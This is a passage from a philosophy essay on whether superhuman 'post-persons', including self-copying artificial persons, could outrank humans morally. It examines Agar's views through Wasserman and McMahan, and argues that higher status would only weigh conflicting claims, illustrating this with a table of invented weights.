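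Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes two separate ways a being could have a higher standing than humans. First, it might have vastly more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality or the capacity to flourish. But we do not think people with stronger emotions or better reasoning deserve more consideration than other people, so a superhuman might be just another equal unless it had so much more that the difference became one of kind. Second, it might have a capacity that we cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel can describe this possibility only in the abstract, but he points out that people who think moral standing depends on several capacities have no clear reason to believe that humans have all of them.

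He adds a problem about artificial persons that could copy themselves and merge again. If one split into a hundred and planned to reunite later, it might be unclear whether to count it as one person or a hundred. For some purposes it might get more weight than a human being only because we could not tell how many persons it was.

Agar thinks we should let cognitively superior beings decide whether a higher status exists, as mathematics students defer to experts. Agar still finds it absurd that 0.999… equals 1, but he accepts it because people who are better at mathematics say so. David Wasserman doubts that superior beings would sincerely conclude that they rank above us, and he doubts that we would have good reason to believe them if they did. Agar relies on Michael Smith's view that moral truths are what ideally rational and informed people would accept. Wasserman replies that Smith points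 only to a gradual consensus about matters such as slavery, women's rights and democracy, which is much less than moral enlightenment by experts.

Smith's examples also count against Agar because, in each of them, people came to reject a ranking that others had thought obvious. The mathematicians who say that 0.999… equals 1 have nothing to gain from it, whereas post-persons would be deciding whether their own interests should come before ours. We might reasonably trust post-persons about physics and still want a better argument for putting their interests first.

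### Counting for more is not owing nothing

Agar thinks post-persons are possible, but he does not conclude that they could do as they liked with us. He assumes that they would respect our moral claims and treat mere persons "exactly as they deserve". He worries that we might deserve little once post-persons exist.

Most people think it can be right to sacrifice a few people in an extreme emergency, such as some workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town. Jeff McMahan suggests that sacrificing beings with a higher status would be harder to justify than sacrificing us. Agar thinks post-persons might also sacrifice us to obtain large benefits. We already experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and we would not give a resulting treatment to a monkey with Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient. Agar concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong. We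 could complain about whoever created them, but not about the sacrifices they justifiably imposed on us.

Part of this depends on why we may not force people to take part in dangerous experiments for the benefit of others. Agar considers that persons might have this protection because they can reason about what to do, or because nobody involved has a higher status than they have. He prefers the explanation based on status, citing the way we treat monkeys. But it strangely implies that a hospital patient would lose the right to keep his kidney when a post-person who needed it arrived on the ward, even though nothing about the patient had changed. Our treatment of monkeys does not establish this explanation either, since monkeys may have less protection because of what they lack, and not because we rank above them.

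Even if post-persons do outrank us, the difference affects only how to resolve conflicts between their claims and ours. Suppose a post-person's claims count ten times as much as a human's, and that before this weighting a life is worth 100 and a finger 5. These numbers are invented, and real claims may not add up so neatly.

| What is at stake | Human claims | Post-person's claim | Who should prevail |
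|---|---|---|---|
| One human life or a post-person's life | 100 | 1,000 | the post-person |
| Twenty human lives or a post-person's life | 2,000 | 1,000 | the humans |
| One human life or a post-person's finger | 100 | 50 | the human |
| One human life, and the post-person loses nothing | 100 | 0 | the human |

An exempt agent could ignore human claims in every row, but a post-person could put itself first only where its own claim was stronger. With a weighting of ten, it would do wrong if it let twenty people die to save itself. With a weighting of a thousand, it could let them die, and could even save its own finger rather than a human life. The last row would stay the same at any weighting, because the post-person has no claim there to multiply.

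That row would change only if human claims fell to zero, which is the status of a rock in Agar's scheme. A rock has no claims because nothing can go well or badly for it, and the arrival of a superior being would not make that true of us. A post-person that saw someone drowning would be obliged to save them if it could do so without any loss to itself or anyone else.
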